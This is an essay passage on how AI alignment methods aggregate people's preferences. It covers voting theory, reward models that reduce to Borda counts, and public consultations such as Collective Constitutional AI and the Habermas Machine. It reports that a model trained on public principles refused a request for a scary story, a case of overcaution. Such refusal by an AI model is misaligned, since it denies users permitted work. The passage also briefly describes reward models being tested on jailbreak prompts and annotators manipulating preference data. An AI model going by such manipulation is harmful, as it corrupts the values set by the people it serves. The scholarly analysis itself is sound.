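A designer can escape Arrow's result only by giving up one of his conditions. The company could use majority voting if people's views always lay along a line, as they do in the example, where B is a compromise and nobody ranks it last. But it would be relying on people never to disagree in more complicated ways. It could use Borda and give up independence. Or it could ask how strongly people feel, but then it would need a way to compare the strength of different people's feelings. Yudkowsky suggests this approach when he says that a strong preference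 of 10% of humanity might counter a muddled preference of 60%. Baum adds that some people hold sacred values, which they refuse to trade for anything else, and two such people may disagree. If the company caps the strength of their views so that it can add them up, it misrepresents both people.

### A private matter put to the vote

Giving everyone's preferences equal weight doesn't give people control over their own lives. The economist Amartya Sen showed this in 1970 with a story about two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

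Under anonymity, a rule must give the same result no matter who cast which ballot, so it can't leave Lewd alone to decide what he reads. Suppose Lewd wants to read a book and Prude wants him not to. If the decision is Lewd's, he reads it. If the two men exchange ballots, Lewd now prefers not to read the book, so he doesn't. The result has changed even though the two ballots are the same, which violates anonymity.

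Sen's theorem shows a further conflict, between personal choice and the Pareto principle, which ranks one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. In his example, either Prude reads a book (p), Lewd reads it (l) or nobody does (n). Prude ranks these n > p > l, since he would rather read the book himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd ranks them p > l > n, because he would enjoy Prude having to read it even more than reading it himself. If each person decides whether he himself reads the book when the alternative is that nobody does, Prude's choice gives n > p and Lewd's gives l > n. Both prefer p to l, so the Pareto principle gives p > l. Together these judgements form a cycle, so every outcome is ranked below another.

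1. Prude should decide between p and n, which differ only in what he reads, so n is above p.
2. Lewd should decide between l and n for the same reason, so l is above n.
3. Both men prefer p to l, so by Pareto p is above l.

Together these give p > l > n > p. Whichever outcome one picks, another ranks above it.

The same problem arises in cases other than the book. Suppose one person has the final say between x and y and another between z and w. Let the first rank w > x > y > z and the second y > z > w > x. Their rights put x above y and z above w, while their agreement puts y above z and w above x, which again makes a circle. If the two pairs have one option in common, a circle of three appears, as it did with the book. The pairs can't be identical, because two people can't both have the final say over the same pair. So no rule that accepts every profile and always leaves a best option can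 satisfy Pareto and also give two people one private decision each.

One response is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives, but then someone has to decide which preferences are meddlesome. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that rights should exclude some matters from collective choice before it begins. Either way, the designer has to add protection for autonomy to the rule, because counting ballots equally doesn't provide it.

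When the company asked a hundred people for one policy, it put a matter of this kind to a vote. A healthy person who will never ask the assistant about dying has the same say as a patient who asks tonight. The company could instead let each user choose between A, B and C, an option that no aggregation rule would have produced. Relatives and doctors might object, since a patient's decision affects them too.

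### How training on comparisons became a voting rule

Chatbot developers hold something like an election when they train a model on people's comparisons of answers. The usual method gives each answer a score u, and assumes that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula suits raters who are all trying, with some error, to judge the same thing, such as the weight of a parcel, but it doesn't describe people who disagree about what a good answer is.

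Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, which the paper defines as the average probability that an answer wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn evenly at random and a model that can give any answer any score.

At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite and doesn't affect their order. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins against every rival, so answers with more wins must have higher scores. In the end-of-life example, B wins 60% of its comparisons with A and 65% of those with C, for a sum of 1.25. The sums for C and A are 0.95 and 0.80. Multiplied by 100, these are the Borda totals in the table above. An engineer who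 fits this model to noisy data therefore ranks the answers by Borda count without intending to, using a voting rule that nobody at the company chose.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie about their preferences. If the C supporters count double, C leads B by 165 points to 160. Six A supporters who prefer B to C can make B win by 166 to 165 by falsely ranking B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, extends this concern to the values of society as a whole, which people could manipulate to bias an AI system.

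Honest answers can still lead to bad results. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. It asks its customers, most of them well off, whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose that hearing about the grant inconveniences each of 80 well-off students by one point and benefits each of 20 poorer students by 50 points. Mentioning it would then benefit students by 9.2 points on average, but 80 of the 100 would prefer not to hear about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. They add that giving more weight to extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

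This example bears on Habermas's claim that participants bring the necessary moral feelings with them. The well-off students may care a good deal about their poorer classmates, but the company asked only what they themselves like to see. If it had asked whether the chatbot should tell students about the grant, many might have said yes. Their moral feelings can affect the result only if the company asks a question that draws on them.

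The researchers also tested what happens when developers combine answers to different questions. They used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the rest. They trained one scoring model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers (49.5%), whereas the combined model was right 68.2% of the time. The mixture of data determined how much harm a helpful answer could excuse, although nobody had decided this.

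The proposed remedy is to have the model learn a range of scores for each answer and judge the answer by the low end of that range. One version reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. Using the low end is a sensible precaution, but it is another substantive value judgment.

### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem allows the model to give each answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) instead studies models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its numerical features. It proves that fitting the weights with the Bradley-Terry formula, or with a broad class of similar methods, can violate Pareto, meaning that the model can score b above a even though every rater preferred a. The model can also contradict the majority on many pairs, even when other weights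 would have agreed with the majority on all of them.

The end-of-life ballots show how a limited model can change the winner. If the model's only feature is how far the assistant engages with the decision, with A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2, a weighted sum can produce only the orders A, B, C and C, B, A, so B can never come first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula gives the feature a positive weight, because the majorities for B and C over A together outweigh the majority for B over C. C therefore wins, although B wins the Borda count and beats both A and C in pairwise votes. Ge and colleagues' result is more troubling because the failures occur even when the model can represent every rater's ranking.

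Large reward models compute far richer features, but Ge and colleagues argue that the final score is still linear once those features are fixed. Training may adjust the features too, so the theorem probably describes real systems only approximately. Ge and colleagues also devised a rule that satisfies both conditions within the linear model.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof of the theorem and say it can be corrected. They report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that the failures also occur when scores are polynomials of limited degree, but found that Pareto holds if the comparisons cover the feature space evenly. Nasipuri and colleagues let each answer's score depart from the weighted sum, and calculate the smallest total departure that satisfies the axioms. A company can't apply these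 adjustments to answers nobody has rated, so it can use only the weighted sum, which may still violate the axioms. On one dataset of real preferences, their weighted sum produced 16.12% fewer violations than the usual method.

Nasipuri and colleagues introduce the axioms by saying that "needless to say" a final ranking should agree with unanimous and majority preferences. Few people would object to following unanimous preferences. But the majority preferred not to hear about the Pell Grant, so a method that always agreed with the majority would leave the grant out. Someone who thinks that a large benefit to a few can outweigh a small inconvenience to many has good reason to want an argument for always following the majority.

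Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, judge methods by how satisfied users are on average. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every option, and use a number β for how reliably the user picks the option with the higher utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

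If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β). At β = 5, a user whose utilities for two options are 1 and 0 picks the better one more than 99% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. So for any method, some population gets only about 40% of the satisfaction it could have had.

Distortion varies greatly between methods. Nash learning from human feedback chooses answers, at random if necessary, so that people would not, on average, prefer any other policy's answers. Its distortion is about β/2, essentially the lowest possible. The distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β when the developer also keeps the new model close to the original, as is normal. It can even be unlimited, depending on how the developer selects the pairs to compare.

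These are worst cases, and typical populations may fare better. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility a minimal requirement, but it is also a utilitarian standard. Assuming that everyone's utility lies between 0 and 1 treats people equally in one sense, but it also means that nobody's need can count for more than one point, however desperate it is. That limit applies even to the students who needed the grant.

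### Preferences in place of values

All of these methods start from preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment to find out what researchers meant by values. Most of the papers didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. The review covered influential papers, so the proportion may differ in the rest of the field. But *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 172 papers and likewise found that definitions of value alignment, where papers gave any, were "diverse and often shallow". Its searches ended in November 2023, and one person coded the papers.

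Ahmed and colleagues build on a critique by Tan Zhi-Xuan, who calls the habit of working with preferences the "preferentist paradigm". They worry that it reduces complex, culturally specific values to choices between two options. Taylor's idea of strong evaluation helps explain what this loses. A rater may prefer one answer because it is shorter and another because it doesn't humiliate the person who asked. She clicks the same button both times, so the model receives two preferences of the same kind, although she would think less of herself if she lost the second and wouldn't care about losing the first.

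Defenders of using preferences can argue that preferences are at least observable, and that developers who interpret people's values for them may get them wrong. This argument is reasonable and appeals to autonomy, but it supports asking people for their reasons as much as it supports counting their clicks.

The philosopher Ruth Chang raises a difficulty about the scores themselves. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) explains her view that two options can be on a par, so that neither is better, though they differ greatly in kind and the choice may matter very much. A dying man might find a few more weeks of treatment and going home to his garden on a par. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as a better hospital bed, should decide the matter, but it doesn't. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent this, because it treats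 two answers with equal scores as exactly equal, and the slightest improvement puts one of them ahead.

Chang thinks people settle such choices by committing to one option, which gives them a reason they didn't have before. If she is right, a tally of other people's choices can't settle the man's question, because the commitment has to be his. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that designers should give the people affected ways to dissent while a system is being designed, trained and used. These concerns don't apply to a developer who only wants to know which of two recipes is clearer.

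### Axioms in plain view

Social choice theorists could object that they hide nothing, since they write down their axioms and anyone who dislikes anonymity or Pareto can reject it. Ge and colleagues say they use axioms because people can legitimately disagree when their values differ, and it makes no sense to treat such disagreement as noise around a correct answer. Taylor's complaint about inarticulacy doesn't apply to axioms stated this openly.

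However, an axiom describes how a rule behaves and doesn't explain why anyone should accept the result. A mathematician can prove what follows from anonymity without having a reason to adopt it, but a company that tells its users the outcome is fair needs one. If the company offers only the formula, its commitment to equal dignity stays hidden.

The people who train models often don't state even the formula they use to combine preferences. Developers had been using ordinary training on comparisons for years before Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it amounts to a Borda count. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's preferences only moves moral theory to another part of the system, often opaquely. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum, who proposed the division into standing, measurement and aggregation.) Their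 argument seems right about training on comparisons, but it is less fair to the theorists, whose axioms let a critic find the moral theory.

The axioms also apply only to people who already have standing. Every definition above begins with voters numbered 1 to n and does not specify how they became voters. The well-owners could vote among themselves on the price of water, with one ballot each, no option favoured in advance and a simple majority to decide. Their vote would satisfy anonymity, neutrality and Pareto even though it excluded the tenants.

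## Values built into group deliberation

If the owners of a well had to justify their terms to everyone who drinks from it, they could not set the price by voting among themselves. Some writers on AI want to build a similar requirement into AI systems. The developer would give a system no list of values, only rules about whom it must consider and how it must justify a decision.

### A constitution without values

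Anthropic's constitutional AI has a model grade answers against written principles, some of which come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *New Perspectives on AI Alignment*, Belliger and Krieger (2023) instead propose a "constitutional AI without substantive values." They reject fairness, freedom, autonomy and human dignity as targets for alignment because the words are vague and people disagree about what they require. They think what matters is how a decision is made.

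The problem they start from is real. A developer who tells a hospital's system to be fair has not told it what to do with one bed and two patients. Process rules can be easier to check, since an auditor can find out whether the system consulted the night nurses without first settling what fairness is. Such rules can also provide for their own revision, and Belliger and Krieger want everyone involved to be able to renegotiate the constitution. They regard companies, users, regulators and software as parts of one network, and their five norms apply to all of it:

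- **Taking account of.** The network looks for everyone who could influence it, has a stake in it or feels its effects. Being affected then gives a person a claim to attention. That is a weak form of equal dignity, since attention is less than equal weight.
- **Producing stakeholders.** The network draws people in as participants, so that nothing operates "over their heads". This is autonomy under another name.
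- **Prioritising, instituting and excluding.** The network works out which participants matter in a situation and gives them settled roles. This takes a standard of importance, and all that the essay adds is that participants with more links become more firmly established. In the village, nobody has more links than the man who owns the well.
- **Localising and globalising.** The network deals first with what is close at hand while remembering the wider world. How far the owners may favour their cousins over strangers is a moral question, and this norm leans towards the cousins.
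- **Separating powers.** The network balances its parts so that none of them dominates, much as democracies separate courts from governments. The reason for wanting this is that domination is bad.

Someone who believes that the wise should rule has no reason to accept the second norm or the fifth. The norms therefore depend on values, which are covert because Belliger and Krieger say there are none. They could answer that the norms come from studying how networks work best, and that a good network is one that constructs information well. But a secret police force listens to everybody and may construct information very well. They would presumably object that it doesn't let the people in its files take part, which is true but counts against the police only if people ought to have a say in what happens to them.

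### A system that has to give reasons

*A Habermasian Framework for AI Superalignment*, a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, builds directly on discourse ethics. It uses Habermas's distinction between instrumental rationality, acting efficiently to reach a goal, and communicative rationality, acting to reach understanding by giving reasons. The draft proposes requiring an AI system to reach decisions it could justify to everyone affected in a fair and inclusive dialogue, rather than just maximise a reward.

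The requirement protects people whom a count of preferences would override. The chatbot that stopped mentioning the Pell Grant had pleased most of its users, but it would have trouble justifying the omission to a student who needed the money. The draft also points out that people will find it harder to check the reasoning of more capable systems, which makes a duty to explain more valuable. The draft is only a roadmap, though, and its introduction says that many of the technical problems are still unsolved. One commenter thought the draft might be too abstract to solve the main problems in alignment.

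The draft proposes to replace substantive rules, such as "never deceive", with procedural norms from discourse ethics. But Habermas counts speakers meaning what they say among the presuppositions of argument, so a constitution built on his theory would still forbid deception and would just call the rule procedural. The draft also proposes to score systems on a "User Agency Metric" and a "Perspective Inclusion Index". A high score on the first is desirable only to people who value autonomy, and a high score on the second only to people who think others' perspectives deserve a hearing.

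Much of the dialogue would take place inside the machine, among sub-agents that represent different human outlooks and debate under the supervision of a rule-enforcer. Someone has to decide which outlooks get a sub-agent. The village's moral diversity includes the owner who believes in his family's rank, so leaving him out would be a judgement about his view. The draft doesn't specify how many sub-agents would be enough or who would authorise changes to the constitution. It does add layers of deliberation between people and AI systems, which are necessary because a simulated tenant can't accept the price of water on behalf of a real one.

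### Asking real people

Developers have also consulted the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the "Habermas Machine", which helps small groups agree on a statement. OpenAI asked people in 19 countries to judge its models' answers. The models in all three trials are out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the designs show where values enter the process.

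| | Collective Constitutional AI | Habermas Machine | OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | 1,002 US adults familiar with generative AI | 5,734 UK adults, most of them recruited online | About 1,000 people who could read English |
| What did the organisers filter? | Participants' statements, after submission | Questions, before anyone saw them | Prompts and answers, chosen in advance |
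| What counted as agreement? | High approval in each opinion group | A ranked vote in a group of about five | A match with a model's reading of OpenAI's rules |
| Who had the last word? | The researchers who edited the principles and trained the model | Participants, on the wording of a statement that bound nobody | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| Could participants change the rules? | They could add principles but not alter the voting | No | They could add criteria for judging answers but not alter the process |

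### Writing a chatbot's principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the American trial. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. In all, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The sample matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools didn't cover. The organisers invited only people who had both read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because less informed participants in the pilots had sent in more spam. At the time, 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but chatbots might also affect people who had never heard or read about them.

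Moderators then reduced the 1,127 statements to 275. They removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, but rewrote them instead where they could. Much of this was routine, but some decisions depended on what the model could do. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. As a result, a participant who thought the model should have the means could not say so through the constitution.

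Organisers also started the vote with 21 seed statements of their own, because people in the pilots had been unsure what to write. One said that the AI should act on "values of universal human equality", and another listed rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, since participants soon had hundreds of other statements to vote on. However, at least nine of the 21, including both about equality, reappear in the finished constitution, alone or merged with participants' statements. This doesn't show that the organisers steered anyone, since people may have liked the statements. Participants could also reject seeds, and the one saying that the AI should support democracy is not in the final text.

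### When 60% beats 83%

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis first sorts participants into groups that vote alike. The score of a statement s is then the product of its agreement rates across the groups:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

Suppose 1,000 people are split into groups of 900 and 100. Statement X is supported by 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one. Statement Y is supported by 60% of each group.

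| Statement | Large group (900) | Small group (100) | All votes pooled | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

Pooling the votes favours X, which has 830 supporters to Y's 600, while the group rule favours Y. Both treat people as equals in some sense. Pooling gives every person the same weight, while the group rule gives every outlook the same standing, so a large group can't impose a principle on a small one just by being large. The group rule is nearer to Habermas's idea that everyone should be able to accept a norm, and the paper says that the measure helps protect against the "tyranny of the majority".

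The drawback is that votes no longer carry equal weight. If ten people in the small group changed their minds and agreed with X, its score would rise from 0.18 to 0.27, but the same change in the large group would raise it only to about 0.182. The rule still satisfies anonymity, because Polis forms the groups from the votes themselves. If two people exchanged all their votes, they would also exchange groups, and the result would stay the same. Anonymity requires only that people's names make no difference, so a rule can satisfy it and still give some people more influence than others.

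The rule also treats a small group's objection the same way whatever the reason for it. Suppose X is the statement that tenants' interests count as much as owners', and the small group is the owners. Their objection then blocks a principle that 83% of the village supports. The rule protects a privileged minority from the majority just as it protects a persecuted one. It also protects only minorities that vote differently across many statements. Wheelchair users whose votes mostly resemble everyone else's wouldn't form a group, and the majority could outvote them on the one statement that mattered to them.

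In the trial, Polis found two groups, which the paper reports as 708 and 386 people, a total of 1,094 and more than the stated sample. To set the cut-off, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, partly to reduce the risk that training would fail. This put the threshold at 0.723. With two groups, a statement that is equally popular in both needs just over 85% support in each to pass. With three groups, it would need almost 90%. Whether a principle passed could therefore depend on how many groups the software found.

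*Alignment as Jurisprudence (2026)* approves of written constitutions because the public can read and debate them, unlike the opaque choices of paid raters. It describes the collective version as "a kind of rule by the majority". That is only partly right, because although a statement needed a majority in both groups to pass, a majority was far from enough.

One failed seed statement would have had the AI put the common good before individual rights, and another would have had it put individual liberty before collective welfare. The groups disagreed about both. The final constitution requires the model to respect human autonomy and encourage the common good, but has no guidance for when the two conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. They also report low polarisation, which they interpret as a sign of common ground across partisan divides. There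 may be some, but people can agree more easily that an AI should be kind than on what it should tell a woman who asks about abortion.

### What the public's principles did

The researchers trained one model on the 75 public principles and another on Anthropic's 58, keeping everything else the same. About half of the concepts in the two sets overlapped. The public principles put more weight on objectivity and accessibility and more often described good behaviour than bad. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. The two models scored about the same in general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful, but the public model scored 0 for harmlessness and the other scored 22, with a margin of error of about 9. The paper calls that difference only just significant.

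On a survey of political opinions, the public model matched Americans' answers less well than the company's model did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this happened because the model followed the public's request for impartiality and so declined more often to give an opinion.

A principle can also have results that few voters foresaw. One principle in the public constitution is to choose the "least scary" answer. Asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote about a girl alone in a house at night. Voters who approved of the principle may have been thinking of threats. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour, and letting them deliberate with one another, which this trial did not do. They had no direct measure of whether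 the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted a year later that researchers had not yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow any particular principle.

### A mediator named after Habermas

The Habermas Machine comes closer to a discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas because he held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. About five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts 16 statements for the group. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule that gives every member equal weight picks the winner. In the experiments, the machine did this several times to give members several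 statements to rank themselves. They then wrote criticisms of their favourite, ranked a revised set and chose between the best of the old and the new.

In 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a skilled mediator. The article's summary lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages. Outside judges thought the machine's statements were less likely than the mediators' to express the writer's own opinion, but their ratings didn't differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the group's views or whether they included the minority's.

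Agreement within groups rose by about eight points on average. The researchers measured it by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. In one set of groups, the share entirely on one side of a question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a comparison where people only read and rated each other's opinions, the score did not change.

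That comparison favours the machine, but it raises a doubt about whether the name fits. Habermas wants the better argument to produce agreement. Here, reading the others' arguments changed little, and a text that the system had selected for its predicted approval brought people together. In the terms of the LessWrong draft, the machine is instrumental, because it maximises a score. The statement may well have worked by making the others' reasons clearer, but it may also have worked by finding words that nobody minded. Tessler and colleagues found that the statements' lean towards the majority did not predict how far people moved towards it, but that doesn't show whether the reasons or the wording moved them. Human mediators had a similar effect in the rounds they won, so the effect may come from mediation in general.

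If the owner and four tenants used the machine to discuss bowing in the street, it might produce the statement that neighbours should greet each other courteously and respect local traditions. All five could endorse this, and the bowing would continue. The revisions might not help the tenants either. Tessler and colleagues found that, on average, 29% of a divided group held the minority view, which had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after criticism. They take this as evidence against a tyranny of the majority. It's a reasonable safeguard for most groups, but in this village it could favour the owner, who is the minority.

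Tessler and colleagues ask whether agreement is a desirable aim, and answer that people may endorse a statement because it reports their disagreement fairly, without coming to share one view. This is a good answer, and in giving it they make explicit the value the machine is meant to serve. They also concede that the machine can't check facts, and that ill-informed or harmful opinions may produce an ill-informed or harmful statement. Before the experiments, researchers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, so the machine was tested on topics where they expected people to remain civil.

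Later commentary has been cautious. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. People in the trial wrote in private and never spoke to one another, and Tessler and colleagues agree that this format loses body language and the chance to form relationships. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, notes that there has been much speculation but relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation.

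### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the principle that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The company's Model Spec already set out how its models should behave. To compare it with public opinion, researchers chose prompts on which people were likely to disagree and wrote or generated four answers to each. Participants each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking the answers, explaining their rankings and adding criteria of their own. About a third lived in the United States. All had to be able to read English, though they could write in their native language.

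A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time on average. If this means picking the same answer out of a pair, the rate expected by chance is 50%. The figure also depends on how the model interpreted the document, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. The model may have agreed with the public partly because it was trained on the preferences of similar people. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

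OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals for changing the document. In one method a model drafted the proposals, and in the other a researcher did. Internal reviewers then adopted some, deferred others and rejected some on grounds of principle or feasibility. Participants never saw the final proposals, and OpenAI concedes that its interpretation may not match what they meant. It also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements with each other for later research.

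(U) requires people to consider what would happen if everyone observed a norm, and by that standard the American trial and OpenAI's fell short in opposite ways. The Americans voted on norms without seeing how a model would apply them. OpenAI's participants saw how models answered particular questions, but not what would follow from giving the same kind of answer to millions of people. OpenAI's reviewers considered that themselves. They asked, for example, whether a permissive rule could allow mass manipulation, which nobody could tell from a single conversation. They had a sound reason to do this, but it meant that the company's own staff did the part of the procedure that (U) assigns to everyone affected.

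OpenAI's more recent *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) keeps this division. Anyone at the company can propose changes, and staff from across its departments approve them. The public has no vote, but can send feedback, publish criticism or take part in projects like the survey, and OpenAI says that many changes have resulted. Users and developers cannot override some rules, mostly those against serious harm. In 2025 the company had already said it was less likely to adopt public proposals about the most authoritative rules. OpenAI may have good reason to keep the final decision, since it bears the legal responsibility, and it has published the Model Spec for anyone to criticise.

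OpenAI is more open about its values than Belliger and Krieger are. It says that it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom", and that if it trained models to decide which instructions were good for society, it would be judging morality on everyone's behalf. It also says that behaving ethically involves value judgements that intelligence alone can't settle. The 2026 account doesn't explain why people whose autonomy OpenAI values should have only an advisory role in writing the rules.

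### Who supplied the moral feeling

Habermas could cite the trials to support his claim that participants bring their moral sensibility with them and that real life supplies the content. In the American trial, several people asked for an AI that was accessible to people with disabilities. None of the 21 seeds mentioned disability, although one was about prioritising marginalised communities, and Anthropic's constitution had no principle specifically about accessibility. Others wrote that the AI should never sexually harass anyone and should respect human autonomy. On the content reading of his appeal, Habermas would expect people to raise such concerns without a theorist telling them that others can be wronged.

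The software in the American trial gave each participant one vote, a rule the participants had not agreed to. The young woman who thinks that elders should decide could have proposed that the AI respect the elderly, but not that elders' votes count twice, because the organisers had already set the voting rule and the platform took statements only about the AI. Huang and colleagues say that every participant had an equal ability to speak and vote, and they present this as part of a fair process. They also say that they tried to make design decisions "as neutral as possible", meaning unlikely to favour particular results. A design that is neutral in this sense can still rest on equal dignity, and so fail to be neutral towards someone who rejects equal votes.

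The organisers also supplied the value of civility. Suppose the owner who is indignant when a tenant fails to bow had written that the AI should teach people to know their place. A moderator would probably have removed this as offensive, and most of us would be glad. But if the trial is supposed to show what people's moral feelings have in common, the moderator has removed some of the evidence in advance. In these trials, whoever wrote the moderation policy decided which feelings count as moral knowledge, a decision the theorist had to make on the evidence reading of Habermas's appeal.

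Group-aware consensus and the Habermas Machine both favor compromise because of how they score statements. The first rewards statements that no group strongly dislikes, and the second rewards statements that the whole group can endorse. Both put a participant at a disadvantage if they think an injustice should be named, however many people it upsets. Tessler and colleagues add that users must be willing to take part in good faith, which is close to the motive reading. The machine relies on people who already want to reach an understanding, as Habermas's imagined community did.

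The strongest evidence for Habermas may be that deliberation can increase support for policies that help people who took no part in it. Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population, who met for three hours in all. After deliberating, 51% agreed that Britain should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter, up from 39%. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The analysis was exploratory, and the assembly heard no expert testimony. People may also have had practical reasons for changing their minds, such as the cost of prisons. Still, some of the change looks like concern for outsiders, which the owners at the well did not feel for their tenants. People still hoping to reach Britain were not in the assembly, and the procedure would not have required anyone to consult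 them if the vote had gone against them.

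## Values built into methods that correct what people say

A tenant who has bowed to the well-owners since childhood may say that she doesn't mind. A vote would count her as content, and so would a discussion unless someone changed her mind. A designer may suspect that she is merely used to bowing and would object if she had ever lived in a village where nobody did it. He could then replace her answer with the one she would give if she knew more. To call this a correction, he needs a standard for what improves her judgement. Few people would deny that knowledge does, but it is harder to say whether anger, calm or prayer does.

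### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man, Fred, who wants a diamond. He asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would carry out his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

He gives several reasons why handing over box A is wrong: Fred would be disappointed, he would later wish he had chosen B, he wanted the diamond and asked for A only because he guessed wrong, and he would have picked B if he had known where the diamond was. These reasons all favour box B, but in other cases they can support different choices. Suppose someone offers a man a drug that will make him permanently content and incurious. He will be happy afterwards and won't regret taking it, yet he might refuse if he understood beforehand what it would do to him.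 A designer would give him the drug if judging by happiness or hindsight, but not if judging by informed choice.

Under the proposal, an AI system would work out what humanity would want after four changes and act on the wishes that agree with one another.

1. People know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
2. They think faster or better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes would see a simpler way after another week's thought.
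3. They are "more the people we wished we were".
4. They have grown up farther together, because a forecast of what someone would become alone in a padded cell would leave out the influence of other people.

The third change relies most on moral judgment. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Hardly anyone would object, but Fred has both the hatred and the wish to be rid of it, and the rule gives priority to the wish. A young man in a clan that admires ruthlessness might be ashamed of his pity and want to be harder, and the same rule would then remove the pity. Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to bring out "the light in human nature", though he adds that he isn't sure. He also wants the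 fourth change to include the social forces that make people nicer. He values niceness and hopes extrapolation will lead to it, but the first two changes don't guarantee that.

Habermas's appeal to moral feelings doesn't settle such cases, because the designer's rule decides which feelings survive.

### What "coherent" requires

Yudkowsky measures a forecast of someone's wishes in three ways. Spread is how unpredictable the wishes are. Muddle is how far they contradict one another, as when a man would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the forecast to the person as he is now. If the distance is short, he would readily agree. If it is medium, he would need long education and argument, and if it is long, he would find the forecast incomprehensible.

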